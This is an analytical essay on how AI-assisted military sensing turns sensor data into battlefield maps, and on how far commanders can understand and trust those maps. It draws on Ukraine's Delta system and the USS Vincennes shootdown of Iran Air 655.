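# AI-driven military sensing: what commanders can understand and when they should trust it

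## Sensors, awareness, opacity and trust

AI-driven military sensing uses software, much of it machine-learned, to turn data from cameras, radars and radio receivers into a picture of where forces are and what they are doing. Armed forces have connected radars to computers since the 1950s. They now collect more data than any staff could review by hand, and engineers increasingly train programs on labelled examples instead of writing their rules. The US Army calls its current version "deep sensing". *Deep Sensing, the New Military AI?*, by Klonowska and van der Maarel, describes the two main deep-sensing projects: HADES, a programme of reconnaissance aircraft, and TITAN, a ground station that combines data from space, air and ground sensors and passes targets to artillery. The paper argues that the word "sensing" obscures how much of the result comes from algorithms. An army that collects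 more data depends more on software to filter it, and that software needs more data.

### From a camera to a map symbol

Suppose a tank stands at the edge of a wood, half under the branches, and a drone passes four kilometres away. At that range the tank might fill forty pixels by twenty. The camera records the light from one side of the tank at one moment, so it misses whatever the branches hide and anything that happened a minute earlier. The radio link has limited capacity, so it carries a compressed version of the image.

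A detector then processes the video. Developers have trained this program on many labelled pictures, as in the Pentagon's Project Maven, to draw boxes around objects and give each box a class and a score, such as "tank, 0.83". From this point people work from the label instead of the picture, so they don't see the runner-up classes (self-propelled gun, 0.11) or the surroundings, such as a tow cable or a farmer standing beside the hull. The score can be read as an 83 per cent chance that the label is right only if developers have checked the scores against results on similar pictures. The detector chooses classes from a fixed list, so a vehicle outside the list gets the nearest label or no box at all. The software also drops any detection that scores below a threshold somebody has set, and nobody further along learns that there was one.

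Fusion software combines reports from several sensors into one track, a running record of an object's position, speed and identity. Suppose a drone detects a vehicle in a wood, a radar followed something moving along the nearby road ten minutes earlier, and a radio receiver has a bearing that runs through the wood. The software estimates how likely it is that all three reports came from one object and merges them if the probability is high enough. The merged track no longer shows where the reports disagreed, so its user cannot see that there may be two vehicles. Merging can also create false confidence by counting one source twice, for example when the drone video enters both as a detection and as an analyst's written report on the same video. Only a record of provenance (which sensors, data and processing steps produced the output) would expose the duplication. Klonowska and van der Maarel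 note that deep sensing also needs algorithms to predict events in places and periods that the sensors missed, so some positions on a map may be estimates rather than observations.

The tank appears on the commander's screen as a red diamond with an oval inside it, the NATO symbol for hostile armour. Unless the designers have made the symbol show the age of the last observation, it looks the same whether that observation is ten seconds or twelve minutes old. In twelve minutes, a vehicle moving at 30 kilometres an hour covers six kilometres. The commander can shell the wood, send a patrol or wait. No step in the chain addressed whether the tank has broken down, whether its crew has left, or whether the enemy parked it there as bait, though the right choice may depend on any of these.

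The chain exists to discard detail, because a staff that had to watch every video would have no time to decide anything. But nobody can recover that detail from the chain's output. The red diamond does not contain the forty pixels it was based on, so a commander who wants to see them has to ask someone who still has the video.

### Perceiving, comprehending, projecting

Mica Endsley, an engineer who was later chief scientist of the US Air Force, gave the standard account of situational awareness in 1995. She divided it into three levels: perceiving the elements of a situation, comprehending what they mean together, and projecting what they will do in the near future. For example, perception is knowing that a tank stands at the edge of a wood. Comprehension is recognising it as the lead vehicle of a company waiting for a bridge. Projection is expecting the company to reach the near bank by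 morning.

A detector provides only part of perception, namely an object's presence, class and location. Fusion extends perception over time and contributes a little to comprehension, for instance when software groups neighbouring tracks into a probable company. People have to work out the rest from things no camera records, such as the enemy's orders, fuel and beliefs about its opponent's plans.

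*Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) reviews mostly American decision-support systems, which are software that offers information or recommendations for a person to accept or reject. It sorts their tasks into awareness, planning and prediction, and finds that vendors often claim a single product does all three. It recommends extra scrutiny for any system that makes predictions, unless the predictions rest on physical laws and directly applicable data, as with the impact point of a ballistic missile. The paper draws a comparison with weather forecasts, which are reliable for only about a week even though people have observed the weather for centuries, measure it well and understand its physics.

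Some uncertainty also remains however much data an army collects. Probasco and colleagues give the example of a coin. Many tosses will show that heads comes up half the time, but they won't predict the next one. An enemy's next move is partly unpredictable in the same way, and the enemy may also change his mind if he learns he is being watched. This limits what an army gains from battlefield transparency, the ability to locate and follow most forces in an area in near real time. Transparency greatly improves the army's perception, but it improves projections only as far as the forces' positions reveal their intentions. Yet Klonowska and van der Maarel report that HADES staff want the programme to supply warnings and "patterns of life" for developing targets. These are judgements about meaning and about the future, although they are presented as sensing.

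### Three sources of opacity

A system is opaque to a user who cannot find out why it produced an output. The cause may be the model, the data or secrecy, and each has a different remedy.

An opaque model is often called a "black box". A neural network turns pixels into a label through millions of learned numbers, few of which stand for anything a person could name. Wood (2024), in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, distinguishes systems that are too intricate for a person to work through from systems whose learned reasoning no person could follow at all. Older AI that follows written rules is less opaque. Balis and O'Neill (2022), in *Trust in AI*, a paper for the British defence think tank RUSI, say rule-based programs are precise and explainable, while neural networks can find patterns where rules are missing and data is incomplete. Many automated weapons contain no AI. An anti-radiation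 missile, one of Wood's examples, homes in on emissions from radar stations and jammers, so its choice of target is easy to explain.

Researchers have developed many methods for explaining neural networks, a good number of them funded by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. *Through a Glass, Darkly* (Marijan, 2025) points to a weakness in one common method, the surrogate model. An engineer fits a simpler model, such as a short decision tree, to the network's predictions and interprets that model instead of the network. Because the simpler model only approximates the network, it may misrepresent what the network does in the case at issue.

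The data would remain opaque even to someone who could read every number in the network. That person might not discover that all the tanks in the training pictures stood on sand in summer, or that the people who labelled them confused two types. UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, lists the quality, availability and bias of data among the technological risks of military AI. Probasco and colleagues illustrate the problem with overhead pictures of Houston, Russia and Germany. A model that has learned to find flooded buildings in Houston will not necessarily find them in the other two landscapes. This is distribution shift, a difference between the conditions in a model's training data and those in which people use it. Operators do not always notice the resulting drop in performance. Users can reduce the risk without examining the model's internal workings, by keeping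 records of where the data came from and testing the model in the terrain where they plan to use it.

Secrecy can make even a simple program opaque, because the information needed to understand it may be in a vendor's files or classified above the user's clearance. TITAN comes from a consortium led by Palantir, an American data-analysis company, with partners including Anduril, Northrop Grumman and L3 Harris. Klonowska and van der Maarel expect the military to depend more on such firms as the volume of data grows. If the contract leaves test results with the firm, an officer may have no right to see them. Marijan distinguishes internal transparency, where a military's own operators know how a system functions, from external transparency, where allies or outside evaluators do. She finds states far more willing to promise internal transparency. They have a legitimate reason, since too much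 openness can show an enemy how to poison a system's data.

Who could answer the user's question depends on what makes the system opaque. If the obstacle is the model itself, perhaps nobody can. If it is the data, the people who assembled them could answer, provided they kept records. If it is secrecy, someone knows the answer but may not disclose it.

Enemy concealment is a separate problem from the opacity of the software. Camouflage nets, radio silence and inflatable decoys limit or falsify what reaches the sensor, and would do so even if every line of code were public. A fully explained detector would still label a good inflatable tank as a tank, although an engineer could show exactly which pixels led to the label. A commander can check for decoys with another sensor or a patrol, but asking the developer would not help. The two problems overlap when an enemy learns enough about a model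 to design patterns that defeat it, and the commander then has to consider both.

### Trust, reliance and two kinds of error

Much of the vocabulary for how people deal with such systems comes from *Trust in automation* (2004), by John Lee and Katrina See, two engineers at the University of Iowa. The paper defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach a goal when the situation is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is behaviour, the act of using what the machine provides. Intentions and circumstances affect whether trust leads to reliance. A commander who doubts a track may fire on it anyway because a missile is two minutes away, and one who believes a track may ignore it because the guns have no ammunition. A log of accepted recommendations therefore measures reliance and is weak evidence of trust.

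Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Lee and See (2004) call too much trust overtrust and too little distrust. They also require resolution, which is how much a person's trust varies with the system's capability, and specificity, which is how closely trust is tied to a particular function and moment. Suppose a detector is right 95 per cent of the time in open desert and 60 per cent of the time in woodland. A user who always trusts it at 80 per cent may be about right on average, but trusts it too little in the desert and too much in woodland. A commander needs trust that fits the conditions at hand. Later researchers have added more terms, including the "warranted" and "justified" trust covered in the review by Mehrotra et al. (2024), but Lee and See's distinctions are enough for most purposes.

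A person can base trust on a system's performance (its record), its process (how it works) or its purpose (what its designers meant it for). Trust holds up better when it rests on several of these. It also changes slowly. In experiments by Lee and Neville Moray on a simulated plant, a fault lowered operators' trust most at first, and the effect then faded roughly exponentially. A model with this lag accounted for 60 to 86 per cent of the variation in how much operators relied on the automation. On a battlefield, such a lag means that people can keep trusting a system that worked in clear weather after the weather has worsened.

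Appearance affects trust too. Lee and See cite an experiment by Michelle Yeh and Christopher Wickens in which more realistic images made people trust and use automated target cues more, and an earlier one in which degraded imagery lowered trust. Neither experiment tested maps, but a crisp digital map could plausibly raise trust in the same way, even when the tracks on it are poor. The research that Lee and See reviewed predates today's neural-network detectors, and much of it used simulated industrial plants and cockpits.

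When the advice turns out right or wrong, and the person has followed or rejected it, four outcomes are possible.

| | Person follows the advice | Person rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice is right** | Sound reliance | Algorithm aversion |
| **Advice is wrong** | Automation bias | Sound rejection |

Automation bias means following wrong machine advice, or missing something because the machine raised no alert. An analyst who skips a frame because the detector drew no boxes on it is still relying on the detector. Lee and See, who write of "misuse", give the example of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*. Its navigation system malfunctioned, and the crew let the ship drift off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. Workload makes such lapses more likely. In the studies Lee and See review, people with other tasks missed failures of reliable automation, while people whose only job was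 to watch it caught nearly all of them.

Algorithm aversion means rejecting machine advice that is right or more reliable than the alternative. Lee and See illustrate the corresponding "disuse" with paper-mill operators who refused to use automated controllers. Aversion can arise when people expect a machine to be perfect and then see it make a mistake. It can then sustain itself, because people who do not use a system see little of what it does well.

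The table sorts single outcomes, and a single outcome is weak evidence of whether a person's trust was sensible. In an invented example, a detector labels 90 of 100 vehicles correctly, and an analyst working alone would get 80 right. If she always follows the detector, she makes ten errors, all of them in the automation-bias cell. If she tries to avoid these errors by overruling it on twenty vehicles chosen more or less at random, she rejects about eighteen correct labels and two wrong ones. Her own judgement gets sixteen of the twenty right, so her general scepticism lowers her total to about 88. She can beat 90 only by overruling the detector where it tends to fail and she does not, which is what Lee and See's resolution and specificity mean in practice.

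### What each person needs to understand

The operator of a sensor or weapon needs to know the conditions in which it stops working properly, such as fog, low sun or the loss of satellite navigation. Wood observes that weapons training already teaches this without turning soldiers into designers or repairmen.

The analyst, by contrast, must decide whether a particular label on a particular picture is right. To do that, the analyst needs the original image, the next most likely classes and the provenance of the track. Lee and See note that automation which only gathers information, such as target cueing, leaves the raw data available for comparison. An analyst with the video can make that comparison, but a commander working from a map usually can't.

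Commanders need to know how far to rely on the whole system, including the people in it. Probasco and colleagues suggest that commanders ask how well defined the system's proper scope is, whether its training data support its conclusions, and how its operators understand its outputs. An accuracy figure alone is not enough, because the share of alerts that are right also depends on the traffic. Suppose a detector flags 95 per cent of military vehicles and wrongly flags 1 per cent of civilian ones. If 20 military vehicles move among 10,000 civilian ones, it raises 19 correct alerts and 100 false ones, so about one alert in six is right. On a road that carries only military traffic, every alert from the same detector would be right. Commanders can understand this without knowing how the network functions, but they need to know what traffic is on the road.

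Much of a commander's trust is also trust in other people. Lee and See use "meta trust" to mean confidence that someone else's trust in the automation is appropriate. A commander who accepts a track relies on the analyst to have checked it and to have known when to doubt it. In 2004, Lee and See wrote that research had largely not explored groups that share responsibility for automation. Balis and O'Neill judge trust at the organisational level to be the hardest part to achieve and arguably the most important.

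According to an old view of trust, a commander would have to understand the machine before trusting it. Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018) trace this view to definitions from the 1980s, in which trust begins with an accurate mental model that lets the operator understand and predict the system. Lawyers have other reasons to ask for understanding. The law of war requires attacks to be discriminating, and the first question in the Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026) is whether an AI process can count as discriminating if nobody can explain its outcome.

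Wood argues that explanations mainly help designers and troubleshooters, and that a combatant who can reliably predict what a system will do may use it responsibly without knowing why it does it. He compares such systems to animals in combat roles, whose handlers learn to anticipate behaviour they cannot fully explain. He also fears that explainability may do harm by making users think mistakes are less likely.

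His argument is strong where conditions are stable. But experience is a guide to how a system will behave only if future conditions resemble past ones, and an enemy works to prevent that. Someone who knows that a detector relies on the outline of a turret can foresee that a net will defeat it, while someone who knows only the detector's record will find out after it fails. However, few commanders will ever have that kind of knowledge, and a partial explanation may persuade without helping anyone foresee a failure. Holland Michel (2020), in *The Black Box, Unlocked*, treats predictability and understandability as matters of degree and asks what level of each is appropriate for a given use. For the officer looking at the red diamond, evidence can address whether a commander must understand a system to trust it properly, or whether it is enough to know how it has behaved, and where.

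## Ukraine: a heavily watched battlefield

Many officers have concluded from the war in Ukraine that a large force can no longer hide. General Patrick Sanders, then head of the British Army, said in January 2023 that satellites, drones, mobile phones and machine learning had made the battlefield transparent. The ambition goes back at least to 1970, when William Westmoreland, the US Army's chief of staff, predicted round-the-clock surveillance and the almost instant destruction of anything it located. Some episodes in Ukraine come close to that. In May 2022 a Ukrainian drone spotted where a Russian battalion meant to cross the Donets River, and artillery hit the troops as they bunched up around the floating bridges. The battalion lost over 70 armoured vehicles and almost 500 soldiers.

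In *At the Other Side of the Hill*, Garnier and Néron-Bancel (2024), two French officers, one of them retired, recount this history. They accept that sensors have made forces far more visible, but reject the usual conclusion that a clear view of the enemy's forces reveals the enemy's plans. Commanders on the small battlefields of earlier centuries could often see most of the opposing army, but feigned retreats and diversions still fooled them. Napoleon's armies moved in separate corps, and a scout who found one corps still could not tell where the main attack would fall, or whether an isolated corps was bait. In Endsley's terms, these commanders could perceive the enemy's forces but could not project what those forces would do next.

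How much the enemy's purpose matters depends on what the commander wants to do. A drone crew can kill a soldier running along a tree line without knowing why he is running, but a general deciding where to keep a reserve brigade has to judge where the enemy means to attack next month. Believers in transparency reply that a defender can manage without guessing the enemy's purpose if drones and artillery can hit any force as soon as it gathers. But that works only if sensors and weapons are dense along the whole front and commanders act on what they see.

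### How Delta builds its map

The Ukrainian software Delta began in the 2010s as a shared digital map. Aerorozvidka, a group of volunteers, was using drones to find targets for artillery, but the reports passed through a chain of radio calls, and the target had often gone before the guns could fire. The army resisted the software for years and kept to its paper maps, according to *Ukraine's Most Potent Weapon*, a New York Times report from command posts on the eastern front (Méheut and Konovalova, 2026). According to The Japan Times (2022), the military headquarters quietly deployed Delta in about August 2022, with access for troops, civilian officials and even vetted bystanders. The defence ministry took it over in 2023.

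Reports now come from drones, satellites, fixed cameras, radio intercepts and reconnaissance troops. CSIS's *Does Ukraine Already Have Functional CJADC2 Technology?*, which describes Delta as of late 2024, mentions centres in eight cities along the front that combine these reports. People still do some of the work by hand. In the command post that Méheut and Konovalova visited, coloured frames appeared on live drone video: green for Russian equipment, blue for Ukrainian forces, and orange where the two were hard to tell apart. A red frame marked a running Russian soldier. A duty officer logged his coordinates in a computer, a diamond appeared on the map of every unit nearby, and within minutes three attack drones were in the air. The first one missed, so the officer sent the location and a video of the attack to drone teams from two other units. The orange frames are useful because they show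 the person watching the video when an identification is uncertain. Anyone who sees only the map depends on the officer to record that uncertainty.

According to CSIS, each object in Delta comes with a classification, an image and information about its source, so a user can contact the person who reported it. The database keeps every entry. An officer showed Méheut and Konovalova the record of one Russian howitzer, which listed when it was first sighted, how many times Ukrainian units had attacked it and which units had done so. The next unit can use such a record to avoid wasting shells on a gun already out of action or repeating a failed attack.

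These checks work better for a single target than for a whole map. Troops add more than 600,000 enemy objects a month, about 20,000 a day, which is too many for staff to call the observer behind each one. Permissions differ between levels of command, and the owner of a video stream decides who may watch it. If an entry began with an automatic detection, a user can judge from the stored image whether the label is right, but cannot find out why the detector chose it. If neither the detector nor a person noticed a vehicle, there is no entry to check.

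The map can also mislead through what it omits, even when every entry on it is correct. Euromaidan Press' *Moscow blinds “eyes” of Ukraine’s partners with phantom advances* relays an example from President Zelensky. Delta shows where Russian troops have entered, but not their losses or whether they are only a sabotage or reconnaissance group. Foreign partners viewing the map may therefore think Russia occupies an area where fighting continues. Zelensky accused Russia of exploiting this gap, which requires no tampering with the data.

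In August 2025, Denys Shmyhal, then defence minister, ordered the armed forces to use Delta at all levels. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s AI war room just got real* (2025) describes it as the military's only operational data exchange tool under that order. Delta's actual coverage is less clear. The defence publisher Janes found it uncertain when Delta would be fully integrated, or whether it would become the main command system, because many units also used a map program called Kropyva. By mid-2026, the Delta family included a module for dividing targets between neighbouring units, which helps them avoid needless repeat strikes, and another for planning drone flights.

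Much of the automated detection comes from Avengers, a ministry program that searches drone and camera video for military equipment. In September 2024 the ministry said it made about 12,000 detections a week. Shmyhal gave a performance figure in October 2025, which two outlets reported differently. UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian government outlet, wrote that automatic detection identified 70 per cent of unique pieces of enemy equipment, in 2.2 seconds on average. RBC-Ukraine called the 70 per cent "recognition accuracy". If 100 Russian vehicles are in view, the first wording means that the software misses 30 of them, and the number of false alarms is unknown. The second means that 30 of every 100 labels could be wrong, and the number of missed vehicles is unknown. A commander would guard against missed vehicles by searching again, and against wrong labels by checking the images.

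The ministry wants to go further. In August 2026 the head of its AI centre showed Méheut and Konovalova SPECTR, a chatbot that draws on Delta and other software. Commanders will soon be able to test it while planning attacks. Most of the AI that already works at the front has narrower uses. *Mapping the MilTech War* (Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues, 2026) finds that AI mainly speeds up data processing, target identification and navigation, while people keep control of lethal decisions.

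### Kharkiv and Kursk

In August 2022 Ukraine gathered five armoured and mechanised brigades for an attack in the Kharkiv region and, according to Garnier and Néron-Bancel, Russian intelligence did not know. Ukrainian officials had spent the summer talking openly about retaking Kherson, in the south, and Russia had moved some of its better units there. The southern offensive was real and began on 29 August. On 6 September the brigades near Kharkiv attacked a thinly held stretch of front at Balakliia, and within days they had reached Kupiansk and Izium. Russian military bloggers had seen part of the build-up and warned about Ukrainian troops near Balakliia shortly before the attack, but the true and much more prominent reports about Kherson probably made their warnings easier to discount.

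The Kursk incursion was harder to conceal. On 6 August 2024 Ukrainian troops crossed from the Sumy region into Russia and soon held the town of Sudzha. Ukraine had not told its allies, and many of its own soldiers learned of the plan only shortly beforehand. Yet Andrei Gurulyov, a retired general who sits in Russia's parliament, said that the military leadership had received a report of the preparations about a month before the incursion and that the response was not to panic. In September 2024 The Guardian described documents that Ukrainian troops said they had taken from Russian positions in Kursk. The documents contained months of warnings about an attack from Sumy, and one from June named Sudzha as the objective. The newspaper could not independently confirm that they were genuine.

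The Ukrainian brigades near Sumy could also have been there to defend the region, since Ukrainian officials had warned that May of a possible Russian attack. Earlier cross-border attacks, by small units of Russians fighting on Ukraine's side, had gone no further than raids. Sharper images of the vehicles in the woods would not have shown whether Ukraine was preparing a defence, another raid or an invasion.

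Garnier and Néron-Bancel describe four ways transparency fails. A commander may see everything and misread it, miss the one thing the enemy hid, believe a deception the enemy staged, or understand the situation and be unable to respond. At Kharkiv, Ukraine hid the brigades it would attack with while a real offensive drew attention elsewhere. At Kursk, if the reports of early warnings are right, Russian commanders misread the warnings or failed to act on them, and left conscripts and border guards to hold much of the border. Garnier and Néron-Bancel find the same kind of misreading in Israel before 7 October 2023. Israel watched Gaza closely, and a few of its analysts warned of an attack, but their superiors ignored them.

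Both offensives surprised Russia's army, so they don't test Ukraine's Delta. Russian war bloggers complain that military bureaucracy has kept their side from building an equivalent, according to the Russian-language Radio Liberty report *Враг на ладони. Как цифровизация и ИИ изменили войну в Украине* (Легалов and Барышников, 2026). Both attacks also came on quiet sectors, and in 2022 the front had far fewer drones than it has now. In the most heavily watched sectors, Méheut and Konovalova describe a "kill zone" several miles wide, where drones can spot and hit anything that moves within seconds. Kharkiv and Kursk are not evidence that five brigades could assemble there unseen.

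Small parties have a better chance of avoiding detection. In March 2025 Russian soldiers moved through a disused gas pipeline to come up behind Ukrainian positions near Sudzha. Ukraine's General Staff said its scouts detected them in time, but the soldiers had already travelled kilometres beneath a battlefield full of drones.

### Decoys, jamming and dispersal

An enemy can mislead automated analysis by giving sensors something false to record, such as a decoy, or deprive it of data by giving them nothing to record. In August 2022 The Washington Post reported that wooden copies of the American HIMARS rocket launcher had drawn at least ten Russian cruise missiles after Russian drones spotted them and passed on their positions. These decoys deceived people, but they could also deceive an automated detector.

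Better decoys also defeat the usual safeguard of comparing several sensors. Garnier and Néron-Bancel describe an inflatable French CAESAR howitzer, made by the Czech firm Inflatech, that imitates the real gun's heat and radar echo. If the shape, temperature and echo all match, fusion software would normally assign a higher probability that the gun is real. A commander would learn more from evidence the decoy's makers had not planned for, such as whether the gun ever fires. CSIS writes that Avengers can tell decoys from real targets and find objects under camouflage, but gives no test results for either claim. Each new disguise is also a distribution shift for a detector trained on older ones.

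Camouflage can either hide a vehicle or change what it appears to be. Saab's Barracuda net hides a vehicle's shape, heat and radar signature. If it works, the vehicle doesn't appear on the map. ADAPTIV, a system from the British firm BAE, covers a tank with plates whose temperature is controlled by a computer, so that the tank looks like a car to a thermal camera. Detection software could then label the tank as a car with high confidence. Garnier and Néron-Bancel present both systems as available but don't report how well either has worked in combat. Darkness also conceals vehicles, and in October 2025 Delta's developers were still working on automatic detection at night.

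Jamming cuts a drone's radio link or its navigation before any software has analysed the data. Aerorozvidka lost all its drones to Russian jamming during the battle for Donetsk airport. Garnier and Néron-Bancel cite a 2023 estimate that Ukraine was losing 10,000 drones a month, more than half of them to Russian anti-drone systems such as the Shipovnik-Aero. Spoofing transmits false coordinates, so a drone may record a real tank but report it in the wrong place, an error that inspecting the image would not reveal. Kostiuk and colleagues note that drones controlled through fibre-optic cables, which appeared in 2024, are immune to radio jamming.

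An army can also attack the people who fly the drones. By August 2025, Ukraine had begun a campaign to kill the operators of Rubikon, a Russian drone unit. The Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, judges that the campaign had greatly reduced the unit's effectiveness by early 2026. After losses like these, an empty area on a map may mean that no enemy is there or that no working sensor has covered it. Someone reading the map can't tell which unless it shows where sensors have recently been.

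Garnier and Néron-Bancel advise command posts to disperse into small groups that seem too unimportant to justify a strike. A detector may still find each vehicle correctly, but software that looks for clusters will find none, and the map will show the headquarters as scattered traffic.

### What the picture does to command

Delta shares information much further down the ranks than most armies allow. Rob Lee, an American military analyst interviewed by Легалов and Барышников, says that even junior commanders can use it, with some limits, while the US Army restricts such access to a narrower group for fear of leaks. A platoon no longer has to ask its neighbours what they can see. Lee calls this wider access a compromise between security and effectiveness, and thinks it has benefited Ukraine. Delta runs on servers abroad, which users at the front reach largely through Starlink, the satellite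 network of the American company SpaceX, so their map stops updating if that connection fails.

With so much information available, attention becomes scarce. Kostiuk and colleagues conclude that visibility alone has not been decisive, and that the advantage goes to the side that filters and prioritises faster. In the bunker that Méheut and Konovalova visited, one duty officer wore two headsets over his ears and a third around his neck. Garnier and Néron-Bancel describe a trap that better sensors can make worse, in which analysts hold back reports because they want more data and commanders put off decisions while they wait for one last item to settle a doubt.

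Live video also draws attention to whatever the camera shows. A senior French officer told Garnier and Néron-Bancel that Ukrainian command posts with drone feeds tended to fire at targets deep behind the front, which their drones could see, and to neglect targets requested by troops in contact with the enemy. This is one officer's account. Better evidence comes from a study of Ukraine's 2023 offensive by Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of RUSI, which Garnier and Néron-Bancel cite. It found that units under fire asked for smoke to cover them, and higher headquarters repeatedly refused because smoke would have blocked the drones' view.

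The refusals are also a case of senior officers making a small unit's decisions. Generals who can watch a platoon on a screen are tempted to interfere, but they may not know what the camera leaves out, such as the state of the men or fire from a cellar. The evidence does not show how often such interference happens in Ukraine. In the bunker, regimental staff coordinated an attack on a single soldier, but they were duty officers who had the video and contacts with other drone teams, so they may have been the right people to do it. Delta can also reduce micromanagement, since junior leaders who see the wider map have less need to ask for instructions.

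There is evidence that sensing has improved decisions. In early 2022, in nearly encircled Kyiv, Aerorozvidka co-founder Yaroslav Honchar used Delta to combine intelligence reports with tips from civilians who had seen tanks pass their houses. Ukrainian troops then struck the weaker points in the Russian columns. A battalion chief of staff told Méheut and Konovalova that artillery used to take at least 20 minutes to fire its first rounds after a report of an enemy position, and now takes three to five. At a 2025 exercise in Estonia, Ukrainian drone units devastated NATO formations in simulated attacks, and one of their officers credited AI with helping to spot vehicles quickly.

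However, Honchar is describing his own creation, and the fighting in Estonia was simulated. The shorter delay before artillery fire helps only if the target is real and worth hitting. These accounts also do not separate Delta's effect from the effects of more drones, better-trained crews and Starlink, and Lee attributes Ukraine's advantage to the combination.

In one case, Delta offered more than speed. Officers of the First Separate Assault Regiment had scattered sightings of Russian soldiers and equipment that meant little on their own. Delta combined the sightings on a map, and together they revealed a hidden Russian artillery crew. This is a modest case of comprehension, since the map showed something that no single camera had. To judge how often to trust such patterns, a commander would also need to know how many turned out to be false.

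## Air defence: the Vincennes and Patriot shootdowns

Investigators of two air-defence disasters could partly compare what commanders believed with what the sensors had recorded, which outsiders can rarely do in Ukraine. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus flying from Bandar Abbas to Dubai, killing all 290 people aboard. In March and April 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, US Army Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. The Vincennes used Aegis, a combat system that connects a ship's radar, computers and missiles. Patriot does a similar job on land. Both systems followed rules that engineers had written and contained no learned model.

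### What Aegis recorded

The best evidence on the Vincennes is the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), which Rear Admiral William Fogarty led and two higher-ranking officers reviewed. Navy engineers copied the ship's data tapes and used them to reconstruct the flight second by second. For most operators, they also reconstructed which buttons the operator pressed and what figures the console showed.

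When the airliner took off, the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in a battle that took it into Iranian waters. A round was stuck in one of its guns, and a hard turn at 30 knots to aim the other threw books and equipment off the desks in the combat information centre, where Captain Will Rogers ran the fight. The flight had left 27 minutes late from Bandar Abbas, an airport that also served the Iranian air force. The ship's Aegis system detected it at 900 feet, 47 nautical miles away. Seven minutes later, two missiles hit it at 13,500 feet.

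According to the tapes, the airliner climbed steadily until the missiles struck, when it was flying at about 380 knots. Its transponder, a radio that answers queries with a code, sent 6760 in Mode III, which civil and military aircraft share. The tapes contain no reply from it in Mode II, a military mode. The altitudes the ship's crew reported matched the tapes until the last minute or so.

| Time (GMT) | Distance in nautical miles | Altitude in Aegis | What the crew said |
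|---|---|---|---|
| 06:50 | 34 | 6,160 ft | An operator announces a Mode II code and a possible F-14 |
| 06:51 | 29 | 7,000 ft | A radio warning gives the aircraft's altitude as 7,000 ft |
| 06:52 | 20 | about 10,000 ft | Another warning gives 10,000 ft |
| 06:53 | 15 | about 11,000 ft | Reports of a descent begin soon afterwards |
| 06:54 | 10 | 12,950 ft | The first missile leaves; operators later remember 6,000 to 10,000 ft |

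The crew therefore had the right figures and read them out over the radio less than two minutes before Rogers began hearing that the aircraft was descending.

Aegis correctly measured the airliner's position, speed and altitude and recorded the right transponder code. Contrary to some later accounts, it did not identify the aircraft, and its radar operators could not tell a large aircraft from a small one. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his review that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify aircraft types, and that people still had to make that judgement. One operator entered the airliner as "unknown, assumed enemy", under a standing instruction that covered every flight from Iran. Another then wrongly tagged it as an F-14 on the large display.

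The code 6760 also could not have settled whether the aircraft was an airliner, because Iranian military aircraft had used every transponder mode and sometimes followed airliner routes. The recorded data fitted an airliner much better than a diving fighter, but someone still had to interpret them to reach that conclusion.

### How the airliner became a fighter

The F-14 label came from a single transponder reading, code 1100 in Mode II, which the ship's intelligence associated with Iranian F-14s. The identification supervisor selected the aircraft on his console as it left the runway and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. He queried its transponder with a separate device, which accepted replies only from a set range. That range stayed on Bandar Abbas until he changed it by hand, so while the airliner flew on, the device could display a reply from a military aircraft parked at the airport.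 This was plausible because a layer of air over the Gulf was carrying radio signals unusually far that day.

The investigators never established which aircraft sent the code. They noted that an Iranian C-130 transport was using a similar-looking code, 11 in Mode I. But the C-130 took off at about the moment the Vincennes fired, too late to explain a report made four minutes earlier. Several people in the room also believed the ship's signals-intelligence section had reported an F-14. The section denied this, but Fogarty thought it probably had done so. Either way, the crew thought they had two independent reports of a fighter.

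Crowe called the false altitude the most puzzling mistake. The tactical information coordinator, a petty officer who helped to manage the air picture, feared that the gunboats would make his superiors forget the aircraft, so he spoke up in every gap on the internal voice circuit. When the aircraft was between 15 and 12 miles away, he began to report that it was descending, although his console showed it climbing. Fogarty suggested that he had confused distance with altitude, or had read out decreasing distances that his listeners took for altitudes. Navy medical specialists proposed "scenario fulfilment", in which a person who is sure an attack is under way unconsciously distorts new data to fit that belief. Three others supported the coordinator's account, perhaps not independently. Some errors also came from faulty memory. One supervisor recalled an altitude of 7,800 feet at six miles,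 but that was the altitude of the falling wreckage 33 seconds after the first missile struck.

A glance at the right console would have exposed the mistake, but the layout of the displays discouraged officers from looking. Rogers and his senior officers followed the battle on four large screens that showed tracks from above. Live altitude appeared only on a small read-out at each console. Rogers left those read-outs to operators who were better trained to use them, and he had set his own display to follow the gunboats. His air-warfare adviser had a read-out directly in front of him but did not check it. He told investigators that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people". The large screen in front of him also showed the 20-mile-wide airway as a single line, so an airliner three miles from the centre could seem to have strayed.

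A reused track number is another possible cause. The Vincennes first numbered the aircraft 4474, while USS Sides, a frigate on the same data link, numbered it 4131. The software matched both numbers to one aircraft and kept 4131. About three minutes later, a British warship's system used 4474 for a friendly aircraft more than 100 miles away, so anyone who asked about the old number could have received an answer about the wrong aircraft. The investigators found that no two aircraft ever shared the number 4131 and ruled out a mix-up on the link. However, the tapes show one Vincennes operator calling up 4474 for five seconds. They do not show what Rogers and his two senior assistants called up at their consoles, so they cannot rule out a misunderstanding among these three over the old number.

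The crew also had reasons to expect an attack. An Iraqi aircraft had hit the frigate USS Stark by mistake the year before. Iran had just moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas, and intelligence had warned of trouble over the Fourth of July weekend. To the west, an Iranian patrol plane was flying as if to guide an attacker. One officer jumped up and called out that the aircraft might be commercial. Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him, but nobody else pursued the suggestion.

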